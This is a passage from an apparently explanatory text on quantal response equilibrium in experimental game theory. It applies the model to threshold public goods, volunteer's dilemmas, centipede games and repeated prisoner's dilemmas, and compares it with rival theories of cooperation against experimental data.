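| 0.2 | 60 | 78 | 69 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 128 | 121 |

The logit predictions use the error parameter estimated from the traveler's dilemma, not one fitted to these prices. Both predictions are somewhat too high, but they match the large difference between the treatments. Unlike some other estimates of precision, this one also worked in another experiment, perhaps because the two games are similar and the same researchers ran both.

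### Public goods with a threshold

In a threshold public goods game, each of N players decides whether to contribute at a cost c. If at least t of them contribute, everyone receives V, including those who gave nothing. If fewer do, the contributors lose their money. A contribution pays off only when exactly t − 1 of the others contribute, because it then makes the difference between failure and success. If each of them contributes with probability p, contributing instead of not contributing changes a player's expected payoff by

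Δ(p) = V × Pr(exactly t − 1 of the other N − 1 contribute) − c.

Contributing is not dominated here if V is larger than c. Whether it is the best choice depends on how often others contribute, so their errors can make it more or less attractive.

Goeree and Holt (2005), in *An Explanation of Anomalous Behavior in Models of Political Participation*, find the equilibrium by drawing two curves. Inverting the equilibrium condition p = F(λΔ(p)) gives

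F⁻¹(p)/λ = Δ(p).

The left side depends only on the errors, and the right side only on the payoffs. Plotted against p, the left side rises from minus infinity to plus infinity and passes through zero at p = 1/2. Each point where the two curves cross is a quantal response equilibrium. In a prisoner's dilemma the payoff curve lies entirely below zero, so the curves can cross only where p is below 1/2. In the threshold game the payoff curve rises to a peak at p = (t − 1)/(N − 1) and then falls. If the peak is above zero, the curves can cross on either side of p = 1/2.

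With ten players, V = 6, c = 1 and λ = 1, Goeree and Holt calculate that 43 percent contribute when the threshold is three, 56 percent when it is five and 27 percent when it is eight. Raising the threshold from three to five makes each contribution more likely to be decisive. At eight, players expect so few contributions that their own would almost certainly be wasted. The 27 percent who still contribute match the rate at which players with this precision make a mistake that lowers their payoff by 1.

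Suppose the group has two thresholds, five and eight, and reaching each brings everyone another 6. A contribution can be decisive at either one, so the contribution rate rises to 73 percent. A threshold of eight is nearly useless on its own, but it becomes worth aiming for once the threshold of five has raised contributions.

When errors are small, the curves may cross three times. Contributions then settle at a high or a low rate, depending on where they start. The middle crossing is unstable because a slightly higher contribution rate makes contributing more attractive, which raises the rate further, and a slightly lower rate has the opposite effect.

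The experimental evidence that Goeree and Holt give for these predictions is less precise than the evidence on the traveler's dilemma. Van de Kragt, Orbell and Dawes found in 1983 that groups succeeded less often when they needed more contributors. QRE predicts this if errors are large enough, but so would almost any theory. Croson and Marks combined several experiments in 2000 and concluded that contributions rise with the "step return", NV/(tc), which is the total value of the good divided by the minimum cost of providing it. QRE also predicts that contributions rise with V and fall with c, but the effects of N and t can be positive or negative, so it only partly supports the step return. Goeree and Holt cite work by Offerman, Schram and Sonnemans as evidence on some of these effects.

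In 1988, Thomas Palfrey and Howard Rosenthal had already derived the result that contributions rise and then fall as the threshold increases. They used a model in which people make no mistakes but differ in how much they enjoy giving. Their model is mathematically equivalent to QRE with the random terms interpreted as tastes.

### The volunteer's dilemma

If a single contribution is enough, the game becomes a volunteer's dilemma. Everyone receives B if at least one person volunteers, and each volunteer pays C, which is less than B. Here, the more often others volunteer by mistake, the less reason a player has to volunteer, so errors dampen one another instead of building up.

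Volunteering instead of holding back changes a player's expected payoff by

Δ(p) = B(1 − p)^(N−1) − C.

In the symmetric Nash equilibrium, players randomise, which they will do only if this difference is zero. The probability of volunteering is then

p* = 1 − (C/B)^(1/(N−1)).

In the mixed Nash equilibrium of the volunteer's dilemma, each player's probability of volunteering, p*, falls so fast as the group grows that a larger group is more likely to have no volunteer. Players are indifferent between volunteering and holding back only if the chance that all the others hold back equals C/B, where C is the cost of volunteering and B is each player's benefit from having a volunteer. This ratio is the same for any group size. The chance that nobody volunteers is C/B multiplied by 1 − p*, so it rises toward C/B as the group grows and p* falls.

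Δ(p) falls as p rises, so the two curves cross exactly once, and the QRE rate lies between p* and one half. Even a player who is certain that someone else will volunteer loses only C by volunteering too, so she sometimes does it by mistake. With a logit response, each player's probability of volunteering never falls below 1/(1 + exp(λC)), so somebody in a very large group will almost certainly volunteer.

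Axel Franzen ran a one-shot version in 1995 with B = 100 and C = 50. The logit columns below use λ = 0.017, chosen here so that 30 percent volunteer in very large groups. All figures are percentages.

| Group size | Volunteered | Nash | Logit | Chance of no volunteer | Nash | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65 | 50 | 50 | 12 | 25 | 25 |
| 3 | 58 | 29 | 43 | 7 | 35 | 19 |
| 5 | 43 | 16 | 36 | 6 | 42 | 11 |
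| 7 | 25 | 11 | 33 | 13 | 45 | 6 |
| 9 | 35 | 8 | 32 | 2 | 46 | 3 |
| 21 | 30 | 3 | 30 | 0 | 48 | 0 |
| 51 | 20 | 1 | 30 | 0 | 49 | 0 |
| 101 | 35 | 1 | 30 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

QRE is roughly accurate for large groups, where the Nash equilibrium is far off. But QRE with selfish players and i.i.d. errors cannot explain volunteering rates of 65 percent in pairs and 58 percent in groups of three, because it allows at most 50 percent in both. Most people volunteered even though, at those rates, doing so lowered a selfish player's expected payoff by 15 points in pairs and 32 in groups of three. Concern for the others, who also gain when someone volunteers, is one possible explanation.

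A later experiment by Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) agrees better with the pure-error model. The benefit was four times the cost, and groups had between 2 and 12 members. In pairs, people volunteered less often than the Nash rate of 75 percent. In groups of six or more, they volunteered more often than the Nash rate, which was below one half. All these deviations were towards one half, as QRE requires. Outcomes without a volunteer became steadily rarer as groups grew from 3 to 12 members.

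Quantal response equilibrium also predicts behavior well when volunteering costs one player less than another. In a mixed Nash equilibrium, each player's probability of volunteering has to make the *other* player indifferent. The player with the lower cost prefers to volunteer unless her partner is very likely to do so, so the partner, whose cost is higher, must volunteer more often. This prediction is implausible, and in experiments the higher-cost players don't volunteer more often.

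*Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, by Kawagoe, Matsubae and colleagues, reanalysed data that Andreas Diekmann published in 1993. The benefit was 100 in every game, and only one player had the lower cost. Each pair of figures in the table gives the percentage who volunteered at the lower cost and then at the higher. The logit column uses λ = 0.03 throughout, a value picked by hand to suit the two-player games.

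| Players | Lower and higher cost | Observed | Mixed Nash | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40, 50 | 67, 45 | 50, 60 | 65, 39 |
| 2 | 10, 50 | 95, 19 | 50, 90 | 88, 24 |
| 2 | 20, 80 | 84, 7 | 20, 80 | 89, 11 |
| 5 | 40, 50 | 30, 56 | 1, 21 | 39, 30 |

One value of λ comes close to all six rates in the two-player games. In the five-player game it predicts the wrong order, since the players with the higher cost volunteered more. At the observed rates, volunteering cost them about 44 points on average, but 15 of the 27 still volunteered. These were answers to a single question, and Diekmann never matched the respondents into groups, so the result needs to be replicated before it can count as strong evidence.

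Kawagoe and colleagues then ran their own experiment in Japan, with two or three players, real payments, and volunteering costs of 200 and 400 yen. They compared models using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters; lower scores are better. QRE scored 406.7, a model with the same kind of noise plus a dislike of unequal earnings scored 410.4, and the mixed Nash equilibrium scored 474.6. The inequality model fitted very slightly better before the penalty, but neither of its extra parameters differed significantly from zero. The researchers' conclusion that altruistic motives play no role in explaining the data is too strong, because disliking inequality is not the same as wanting others to benefit, and they did not test a model in which players value other people's earnings.

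## Games played in sequence: the centipede game and repeated dilemmas

When players move in turn, they have to allow for later mistakes. A small chance of an error near the end of a game can make cooperation at the start profitable, even for a selfish player who expects the others to be selfish too.

### Agent QRE

Agent QRE, the version that McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games*, treats a player as a team of agents, one for each decision point. Each agent errs independently and knows how often the later agents will err, including those on her own team. At decision point h, the probability of action a is proportional to

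exp(λV(a, h)),

where V(a, h) is the expected payoff from choosing a, given that play has reached h and that everyone chooses with error from then on.

The usual example is the centipede game, in which two players take turns to either take the larger share of a growing pot or pass. The economist Robert Rosenthal devised it in 1981. In the four-move version that McKelvey and Palfrey used, each pass doubles the pot:

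| Where the game ends | Player 1 receives | Player 2 receives |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 takes at move 1 | $0.40 | $0.10 |
| Player 2 takes at move 2 | $0.20 | $0.80 |
| Player 1 takes at move 3 | $1.60 | $0.40 |
| Player 2 takes at move 4 | $0.80 | $3.20 |
| Nobody takes | $6.40 | $1.60 |

At move 4, player 2 gets twice as much by taking as by passing. If player 1 expects her to take, he should take at move 3, which gives her a reason to take at move 2 and him a reason to take at move 1. Selfish players who never err therefore end the game at once and share 50 cents.

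This reasoning is fragile, because passing is worthwhile whenever the chance that the other player will pass exceeds one in seven. Passing halves a player's payoff if her opponent then takes, but quadruples it if her opponent passes and she takes at her next turn (or the game ends there).

At λ = 1.70 per dollar, player 2 loses $1.60 by passing at move 4, so she takes with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−1.70 × 1.60)) = 0.94.

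Player 1 can take $1.60 at move 3. If he passes, he expects

0.94 × $0.80 + 0.06 × $6.40 = $1.15.

Passing is still a mistake, because 6 percent is less than one in seven, but it now costs him only 45 cents. He makes this mistake 32 percent of the time, which is well above one in seven, so at move 2 player 2 does better by passing. Working back to the start gives:

| Move | Payoff from taking | Expected payoff from passing | Probability of taking |
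|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $3.20 | $1.60 | 94% |
| 3 | $1.60 | $1.15 | 68% |
| 2 | $0.80 | $1.25 | 32% |
| 1 | $0.40 | $1.06 | 25% |

Passing at moves 1 and 2 is no longer an error, so the ceiling of one half doesn't apply there. Georgalos (2019) points out in *Comparing Behavioural Models Using Data from Experimental Centipede Games* that the ceiling still holds wherever taking has the higher expected payoff.

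### The 1992 experiment

In *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1992) had participants play the game repeatedly with changing partners. Some played a four-move version and others a six-move version, in which the pot kept doubling and the largest possible payoff was $25.60. Only one of the 138 participants took the money at every opportunity, according to Caltech's magazine *Engineering & Science* (1994).

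McKelvey and Palfrey first explained the results by supposing that a few people are altruists who always pass, and that everyone knows this. Selfish players then imitate the altruists by passing early, and take later. McKelvey and Palfrey estimated that 5 percent of players were altruists, according to *Non-Equilibrium Play in Centipede Games* (Iriberri, Kovarik and Garcia-Pola, 2016). An altruist need not be very generous, since a person who values the other player's money two sevenths as much as her own will always pass.

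Five percent is below one in seven, but selfish players who imitate the altruists raise the share who pass above that threshold. In the four-move game, suppose that 35 percent of second players pass at move 2, and that one in seven of them is an altruist. Player 1 is then indifferent at move 3 and strictly prefers to pass at move 1. If players make no mistakes, only altruists pass at move 4, and selfish players take with rising probability before that.

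The table compares this error-free equilibrium with two fitted models from McKelvey and Palfrey's *Erratum to: Quantal response equilibria for extensive form games* (2015), which corrected some of the figures in their 1998 paper. The first model is agent QRE with selfish players, and the second adds a small share of altruists. Each take rate is a percentage of the games that reached that move.

| Game and move | Games reaching it | Observed | 5% altruists, no errors | Agent QRE | Agent QRE plus altruists |
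|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-move, 1 | 281 | 7 | 0 | 25 | 9 |
| Four-move, 2 | 261 | 38 | 65 | 32 | 31 |
| Four-move, 3 | 161 | 64 | 86 | 68 | 78 |
| Four-move, 4 | 57 | 75 | 86 | 94 | 94 |
| Six-move, 1 | 281 | 1 | 0 | 24 | 3 |
| Six-move, 2 | 279 | 6 | 0 | 25 | 6 |
| Six-move, 3 | 261 | 21 | 0 | 24 | 9 |
| Six-move, 4 | 205 | 53 | 65 | 48 | 54 |
| Six-move, 5 | 97 | 73 | 86 | 84 | 87 |
| Six-move, 6 | 26 | 85 | 86 | 98 | 93 |

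Agent QRE reproduces the general rise in taking with one parameter and without assuming that players are generous. It fits far better than a model in which errors don't depend on payoffs. That model fits no better than assuming players toss a coin at every move. Agent QRE's predictions are close in the middle of both games.

The model fits poorly at the first and last moves. In the six-move game, it predicts that 24 percent of players will take at the first move, but almost nobody did. At the last move of the four-move game, 14 of 57 players passed, while the model predicts three or four. Expectations about what the other player will do next cannot explain those passes, because no one moves afterwards.

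We would expect both failures if people are less precise per dollar when more dollars are at stake. A fixed λ then predicts choices that are too random in the early moves, which involve cents, and too accurate in the late moves, which involve dollars. In the four-move game, the first-move choices alone imply a precision of a little over 3 per dollar, given how later movers actually behaved, while the last-move choices alone imply 0.7. The fitted λ also falls from 1.70 in the four-move game to 0.61 in the six-move game, and the confidence intervals are far apart.

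McKelvey and Palfrey ran another 100 four-move games with every payoff multiplied by four. Players took at the first move in 15 percent of them, according to EconPort, an economics teaching site. Agent QRE predicts 67 percent with λ fixed at 1.70, and 24 percent with λ at 0.61, the value from the six-move game, whose last four moves have these same payoffs. Higher stakes made people take sooner, but by much less than a constant λ implies.

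Another problem applies to every regular QRE, not just the logit form. Because a quarter of players passed at move 4, player 1 would have earned $2.18 on average by passing at move 3, compared with $1.60 by taking. In any regular QRE, player 1 would therefore pass more than half the time at move 3, but 64 percent took. The evidence is only moderately strong, since it rests on 57 last-move choices. Players may have disliked the risk or failed to foresee how often others would pass.

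Adding altruists improves the log-likelihood by 22 points in the four-move game and 80 in the six-move game, a large gain for one extra parameter. The estimated share of altruists is 4 percent in the four-move game and 3 percent in the six-move game, and λ roughly doubles in both. The 1998 paper concluded that agent QRE can account for behaviour previously attributed to altruism. That is fair for the overall pattern, but agent QRE with altruists fits much better, mostly because it corrects the predictions for the first moves. It still predicts too little passing at the end.

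None of these fits allows for learning. *A Statistical View of Learning in the Centipede Game* (2010) reanalysed the same data and found that, on average, players moved towards the equilibrium with repetition. *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015) reports a replication in which play moved towards immediate taking somewhat faster.

### Separating error from limited reasoning

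Keeping the pot constant removes the altruist's motive for passing, because passing then only makes the split more unequal. Mark Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey tested this in *An experimental study of constant-sum centipede games* in 1996. The players started with an even split, so fairness also favoured taking at once. Fewer than half of the first-round games ended at the first move, though players came closer to the equilibrium with practice. Error can explain this, and so can level-k and cognitive hierarchy models, which assume that people expect others to think fewer steps ahead than they do.

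Iriberri and colleagues argue that neither the game with a doubling pot nor the one with a constant pot separates these accounts well. They designed 16 centipede games in which the accounts predict different choices, including some where the pot shrinks and some where it rises and falls. Participants planned their moves in advance and learned nothing about others' choices until the end. The researchers then estimated what mixture of types best explained each person's whole set of plans, which let them compare the theories on the same people.

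In most of the games, only about 10 percent of participants took at the first move. Level-k reasoning and QRE, each applying to different people, explained most of the remaining behaviour, while altruism and similar motives explained very little. The estimated mixture also predicted choices in games left out of the estimation. These results are good evidence that some people pass because of payoff-sensitive error, but they also mean that a single λ fitted to everybody will partly measure other causes of passing.

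Georgalos found that agent QRE fitted centipede data better when the model allowed players to be risk-averse and to overweight small probabilities. This version outperformed both level-k and QRE with altruism, including on data not used for fitting. A player who overweights the small chance of a pass at the last move has a reason to pass earlier, so the model can explain the same amount of passing with less noise.

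### Choosing move by move or in advance

Standard game theory makes the same prediction whether people choose as the game unfolds or submit a plan beforehand, but agent QRE does not. In the four-move game above, passing at the last move costs player 2 $1.60 if she has already reached it. At the fitted rates, player 1 passes twice in only 24 percent of games, so planning in advance to pass there costs her 38 cents on average. At λ = 1.70, she would pass about a fifteenth as often as she takes if she chose on reaching the last move. If she planned in advance, she would choose "always pass" about half as often as "pass once, then take". Player 1, expecting such mistakes, would pass more too.

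The number of options also matters. In a six-move game, each player has three decisions. A player who chooses at random at each move takes at her first opportunity half the time, but one who picks at random from four plans (take at the first, second or third opportunity, or never) does so a quarter of the time.

*Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested these effects with 192 people at two Californian universities. Each played six different six-move games in three ways: move by move, by picking one of the four plans, and by stating a choice for all three decisions, even those an earlier choice had ruled out. Participants got no feedback until they played move by move, which always came last.

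Games ended at move 4.00 on average when people picked from four plans, and at move 3.86 both when they stated all three choices in advance and when they played move by move. The delay is small but statistically significant, and it is in the direction agent QRE predicts. The model also predicts that people will generally take later when they state their choices in advance than when they play move by move, but the averages for these two methods were almost identical. Only one of the six games showed a significant difference between them, in the predicted direction.

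Hu and colleagues designed the experiment around a cognitive hierarchy model, which predicts a delay only for the list of four plans. The model correctly predicted the directions of the effects but not their sizes, and adding logit errors improved its log-likelihood by 343 points. Agent QRE, which includes the errors but assumes correct expectations, was 59 points behind the combined model. Nearly all of that gap came from two of the methods, and when people stated all three choices, agent QRE fitted as well as the combined model. Noise therefore seems to matter more than limited reasoning in these data, although both improve the fit.

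The experiment also bears on the 16-game study, whose participants chose from lists of plans. That study's team has since compared such lists with move-by-move play, and games ended later with the lists in three of four cases. The way people enter their choices probably explains some of the passing in experiments of this kind.

### Why repetition removes the ceiling

The ceiling on selfish players' cooperation belongs to the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. When the same players meet again, cooperation today can buy cooperation tomorrow.

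Suppose a dilemma with T = 10, R = 5, P = 1 and S = 0 is repeated many times, and the partner cooperates with probability γ after you cooperate and α after you defect. (This α is not the weight on other people's money.) In the long run, always cooperating earns 5γ per round and always defecting earns 1 + 9α. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.2, these are 4.5 and 2.8. A selfish player choosing between the two policies would therefore cooperate more than half the time, and more noise would make her cooperate less.

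*Quantal response equilibrium for the Prisoner's Dilemma game in Markov strategies* (Kozitsina, Kozitsin and Menshikov, 2022) applies QRE to the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A player using a Markov strategy reacts only to the previous round, and the strategy here consists of two numbers, γ and α. Each number is a logit response to the long-run payoffs from setting it to 1 or 0, with the player's other number and the opponent's strategy held fixed.

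Kozitsina and colleagues compare the equilibria with 14 experiments. In each, 12 strangers played repeated dilemmas, got to know one another, and then played again in two groups of six. Cooperation rose from 22 to 58 percent. They report that high precision (λ above about 5) describes the low-cooperation behaviour and lower precision describes the high-cooperation behaviour. In a preprint of the same work, *Mutual cooperation and tolerance to defection in the context of socialization* (2022), they conclude that socialization "reduces the level of rationality".

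This seems to redescribe the cooperation more than explain it. The payoffs were the same before and after the groups socialized, so only λ can change in the model, and the researchers fitted it to the cooperation they had observed. Socializing could just as easily have made participants care about each other, or trust each other to return cooperation, and the model would represent any of these changes as a lower λ.

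The equilibrium doesn't reach 58 percent either. At λ = 0, γ, α and the cooperation rate are all one half. Solving the equations at λ = 1 gives γ = 0.39 and α = 0.27, which implies 31 percent cooperation, and the point Kozitsina and colleagues report near λ = 5 implies about 29 percent. Repetition removes the ceiling in principle, but along this part of the curve noise weakens the link between one player's choice and the other's next choice, which reduces the reason to cooperate. Kozitsina and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain the most cooperative participants and, in the preprint, that the boundary may be a coincidence.

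Their account has a testable implication. The gap between γ and α falls from about 0.3 near λ = 5 to 0.12 at λ = 1 and zero at λ = 0, so if socializing made people noisier, they should have responded less to what their partners had just done. There is no reason to expect this if socializing instead made them more trusting or more generous.

### Mistakes against a robot

In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) used computer partners to study mistakes in repeated dilemmas. Participants knew that the computer would cooperate until they defected once, then defect in every round after that. After each round, the game continued with a known probability δ.

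Mutual cooperation earned 75 points a round, mutual defection 30, and defecting against a cooperator 120. Always cooperating earns 75/(1 − δ) in total, and always defecting earns 120 + 30δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating earns more when δ is above 0.5, so there is a single correct policy at each of the six values of δ in the experiment.

First-round cooperation rose from 9.5 percent at δ = 0.1 to 76 percent at δ = 0.7. Hardly anyone can have cooperated for the computer's benefit, so self-interest alone can produce about that much cooperation. Over all the games, people cooperated too often in first rounds (48 percent, when the correct figure was 33 percent) but too rarely across all rounds (50 percent, when it was 56 percent).

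Logit errors reproduce part of this. If people choose between always cooperating and always defecting with λ = 0.03 per point, the predicted average for the first round is also 48 percent. But the model predicts 23 percent cooperation at δ = 0.1 and 86 percent at δ = 0.7. People made fewer mistakes than predicted at δ = 0.1 and more at δ = 0.7, even though a mistake loses more points at δ = 0.7 (60, against 40).

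Some later mistakes are easier to recognise. Once a participant has defected, the computer will never cooperate again, so cooperating only loses money. Just over half of participants still cooperated after defecting at least once, and 24 percent did so in three or more games. Participants with higher scores on a cognitive reflection test made this mistake less, as we would expect if it is a real error. But the high scorers were more likely to start by cooperating and then defect, perhaps because they were trying to guess the last round. That is also a mistake against this opponent, and it looks deliberate rather than random.

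Duffy and colleagues suggest that people who find the problem hard fall back on a personal default. In their model, noise pulls each person towards her own habit, whereas in QRE it pulls everyone towards cooperating with probability one half. The low scorers' cooperation did depend on how patient they said they were, which should have been irrelevant. Such defaults could also explain why some people cooperated consistently in one-shot games, which independent errors failed to explain.

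### Generosity when cooperation pays

In *Who Cooperates in Repeated Games*, Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand (2014) asked whether generous people account for the cooperation between human partners. Their 278 participants played repeated donation games, in which cooperating gave the partner 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4 times what it cost the cooperator. Each round had a 7/8 chance of being followed by another. Afterwards, each participant could give part of $6 to a stranger.

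At the lowest benefit from cooperation, always defecting is the only equilibrium for selfish players, and people who gave more to the stranger also cooperated more. At the three higher benefits, where selfish players can sustain cooperation, giving did not predict cooperation. Most participants rated their own long-run earnings as a more important reason for cooperating than helping their partner or doing what was right. Adding altruism to the payoffs, which improves QRE so much in one-shot games, predicted too much cooperation here when the benefit was high. Play at the higher benefits differed from money-maximising play mainly because too many people always defected, and altruism does not account for that.

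Errors had a different role in this experiment because the researchers introduced them. The computer reversed one intended move in eight, and a player who saw her partner defect could not tell whether he had meant to. When cooperation brought higher benefits, many players waited for a second or third defection before retaliating, and this earned them more money. Players who were more willing to attribute an unprovoked defection to the computer cooperated more. Generosity towards the stranger did not predict who would give a partner the benefit of the doubt.

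## Rival explanations compared on the same data

Several theories compete with QRE to explain one-shot cooperation. Some assume different preferences, some assume people believe that one player's choice is linked to another's, and some assume limits on how well people reason or learn. Most imply a rule for when a player cooperates in the donation game, so we can compare them by how that rule depends on b and c.

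### Caring about totals or about equality

Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin proposed in 2002 that people care about their own earnings, the group's total, and the earnings of whoever has least. In the form that Capraro and Halpern give, a player maximises

(1 − a) × own earnings + a × [d × lowest earnings + (1 − d) × total earnings].

Suppose she expects her partner to cooperate with probability p. She then cooperates in the donation game when

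a[(1 − d)b + dp(b + c)] ≥ c.

If d is 0, this reduces to ab ≥ c, the rule players in the altruism-plus-error model would follow if they never erred. If d and p are both one half, a must be at least 0.40 when giving up 10 cents brings the partner 30, but only 0.21 when it brings him 60. More people should therefore give when the benefit is higher.

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 that people dislike unequal earnings. In a two-player game, a player subtracts e for each cent by which she is behind and g for each cent by which she is ahead, with e at least as large as g. When only one player gives, the gap between them is b + c, so she cooperates when

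[pg − (1 − p)e](b + c) ≥ c.

Because e is at least as large as g, this requires p to be above one half. In the experiment by Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini, 23 percent cooperated when mutual cooperation paid $3. By the same reasoning, if inequality aversion were the whole explanation, each of those cooperators must have expected most people to cooperate.

Each theory explains evidence that the other does not. Fehr and Schmidt's theory explains why Schneider and Shields's row players cooperated less when cooperating would have left them with less than the other player, whereas Charness and Rabin's theory predicts no such drop. But Capraro and Halpern cite an experiment in which over 90 percent of people preferred to give a stranger a dollar rather than burn it, while someone who only dislikes inequality would burn it.

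Neither theory explains the size of the effects in the traveler's dilemma very well. When the bonus is 5 cents, undercutting a partner's claim of 300 by one cent earns a player 4 cents and costs the partner 6. To forgo this gain, a player who cares about totals must value her partner's money at two thirds of her own. If she cares only about the worst-off person, the weight a on that person's payoff, with 1 − a on her own, must be at least 0.4. Yet close to 80 percent of Goeree and Holt's students claimed the maximum, and the weight on others' money estimated from one-shot public goods games was only 0.10. QRE explains high average claims in this game without assuming any generosity.

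### Fear of detection

Capraro and Halpern's theory of translucent players leaves preferences alone and changes beliefs. A player who intends to cooperate expects her partner to cooperate with probability β. She also believes that if she switched to defecting, he would notice with probability α and defect too. (This α is a probability, not a weight on someone else's money.) Capraro and Halpern show that cooperating then earns her βb − c on average and switching earns her (1 − α)βb, so she cooperates when

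αβb ≥ c.

The product αβ has the same effect here as the weight an altruist puts on her partner's money, so an experiment that varies only b and c cannot distinguish fear of detection from altruism.

Varying m or the group size cannot distinguish translucency from linear altruism either, because translucency's condition for contributing to a public good, αβm(N − 1) ≥ 1 − m, has the same form as the altruist's. At m = 0.3, αβ has to be at least 0.78 in groups of 4, 0.06 in groups of 40 and 0.02 in groups of 100. Like linear altruism, translucency therefore predicts more cooperation in groups of 100 than in groups of 40, which Isaac, Walker and Williams did not find.

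Experiments that rule out detection are more informative. Translucency explains why Shafir and Tversky's players cooperated much less once they knew their partner's choice, since the partner could no longer detect a planned defection and react to it. Charness and Rabin's model of social preferences doesn't explain this, because anyone willing to cooperate when their partner's choice is unknown should also cooperate when they know the partner has cooperated.

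Other evidence suggests that fear of detection is at most part of the explanation. In the sequential games of Baader and colleagues, second movers often returned cooperation, even though the first mover could not take back a move. In the experiment by Cox and colleagues, people cooperated almost as often against an earlier participant's choice as against each other. That comparison is imprecise, but it suggests that altruism and translucency explain little of the cooperation in that game.

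### Forecasting what a coalition would earn

Capraro's cooperative equilibrium has no free parameters. In *A Model of Human Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, players compare what they would earn by acting separately with what they would earn by acting as a team. For a prisoner's dilemma, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Acting separately, each player expects P.
2. Acting as a team, each could gain T − R by defecting but would lose R − P if both defected. Players put the probability that a partner abandons the team at q = (T − R)/(T − P).
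3. The team forecast is (1 − q)R + qS.
4. If this is higher than P, players consider only combinations of choices that give each of them at least the forecast. Each then cooperates just often enough to reach it.

In a game with T = 20 cents, R = 15, P = 5 and S = 0, q is one third and the forecast payoff is 10 cents, which players earn on average if they cooperate half the time. In two treatments of an experiment with these payoffs, 58 and 65 percent cooperated.

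In the donation game, the formula becomes (b − 2c)/(b − c) when b is above 2c, and zero otherwise. When b is ten times c, it gives 89 percent, fairly close to the nearly 80 percent cooperation in the 10-cent transfer experiment. But it gives zero when b is twice c, although participants at that ratio transferred about half their money. It also predicts no cooperation in the Andreoni-Miller game, where 10 to 20 percent cooperated.

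The experiment by Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini shows the same problem. The table gives cooperation in percent as the reward for mutual cooperation, x, rises:

| x | Observed | QRE with selfish players, fitted λ | Cooperative equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 23 | 36 | 0 |
| $4 | 34 | 38 | 5 |
| $5 | 51 | 41 | 39 |
| $6 | 60 | 43 | 75 |

Cooperative equilibrium overestimates how much the reward affects cooperation, and pure error underestimates it. The predictions of QRE are closer on average, but it had the advantage of a parameter fitted to these data.

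### Capraro and Halpern's scorecard

Capraro and Halpern check rival theories against six regularities: the effects of cost and benefit in the prisoner's dilemma, the bonus in the traveler's dilemma, m and group size in public goods games, and the number of sellers and the lowest allowed price in price competition. They conclude that only translucency and Charness and Rabin's theory reproduce all six, though another theory of inequality aversion might too.

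They reject QRE solely because it limits selfish players' cooperation to at most one half, although QRE with selfish players correctly predicts the effects of cost, m and the bonus. It should also predict lower prices when there are more sellers. If the lowest price wins the whole market and rivals choose prices at random between 0 and 100, the best price is 50 against one rival and 25 against three. QRE with selfish players does not predict the effect of the benefit, or of group size at a fixed m, but QRE with altruism predicts both.

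Two of their formulas need correcting. For Fehr and Schmidt's theory, they report that full contribution can be an equilibrium in a public goods game if everyone's g is at least (1 − m)/m. But someone who contributes a dollar less than the others ends up a whole dollar ahead of them, so the threshold is 1 − m. At m = 0.5 that is 0.5 instead of 1. They also say that the theory makes no clear prediction about group size. If the others contribute everything with probability p and nothing otherwise, a player contributes when

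pg − (1 − p)e ≥ 1 − m.

The number of players does not appear in the theory, so it predicts no effect of group size. The evidence on group size is mixed, so this shouldn't count heavily against the theory.

Their condition for translucent players in the traveler's dilemma is too lenient. It allows someone who expects no detection to claim the maximum, although undercutting by a cent would earn her more. With claims from 180 to 300, a bonus of k and α below one half, she resists undercutting by a cent only if

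k ≤ (1 + 119α)/(1 − 2α).

High claims require a detection probability of 3 percent when the bonus k is 5, but 37 percent when k is 180. Translucency therefore predicts that high claims disappear as the bonus grows, as they did in Goeree and Holt's one-shot experiment.

A more general weakness is that the scorecard records only the direction of each effect. Capraro and Halpern assume that the population includes people with every combination of α and β, so any change that relaxes the condition for cooperating must add some cooperators. Almost any theory with a threshold for cooperating and enough variation among people would pass this test.

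### Limited reasoning, sampling and imitation

In level-k models, people differ in how many steps ahead they think. Level-0 players choose at random, level-1 players respond to level-0 players, level-2 players respond to level-1 players, and so on. In cognitive hierarchy models, each level responds to a mixture of all the lower levels. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone above level 0 defects, so the cooperation rate is half the share of level-0 players, whatever the payoffs. If the higher levels make quantal errors, cooperation falls as its cost rises, but in the donation game it still does not depend on the benefit.

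The payoff sampling model of Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein assumes that people try each action and adopt whichever earned the most. In equilibrium, the share of people who adopt an action this way equals the share already using it. Suppose a player tries each action once in a prisoner's dilemma where a share p of people cooperate. Cooperating earns her more only if she meets a cooperator when she cooperates and a defector when she defects, which has probability p(1 − p). That is less than p whenever anyone cooperates, so the only equilibrium has no cooperation.

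The result is different when players try each action twice in the donation game. If b is above 2c, cooperating does better whenever a player meets more cooperators while cooperating than while defecting, and cooperation settles at about 28 percent however large b becomes. More trials cannot raise it above one half, because for every draw of partners that makes cooperating look better, an equally likely draw with the two sets of partners swapped makes defecting look better.

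Evolutionary models replace deliberate choice with the spread of successful strategies. *Stochastic evolutionary dynamics resolve the Traveler's Dilemma* (2012) studies a finite population in which mutation also introduces random strategies. When selection is weak, so that earnings only slightly affect which strategies spread, selection can favour high claims if the bonus is small. A version with two parameters, the strength of selection and the mutation rate, reproduces data from an experiment. Much as in QRE, high claims do well when other claims vary widely, with weak selection in place of a low λ. But in a donation game in a large, well-mixed population, cooperators and defectors receive the same benefits and only cooperators pay, so cooperation should stay below one half if mutation is equally likely in either direction.

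M equilibrium, introduced by Jacob Goeree and Philippos Louis, drops both the logit formula and the assumption that beliefs are correct. It requires only that players choose an action more often if they believe it pays more, and that the order of payoffs they expect matches the true order. In a prisoner's dilemma, defection pays more whatever a player believes about the other, so M equilibrium allows any pair of cooperation rates below one half. This range stays the same as the cost of cooperating rises, so the theory does not predict that cooperation will fall.

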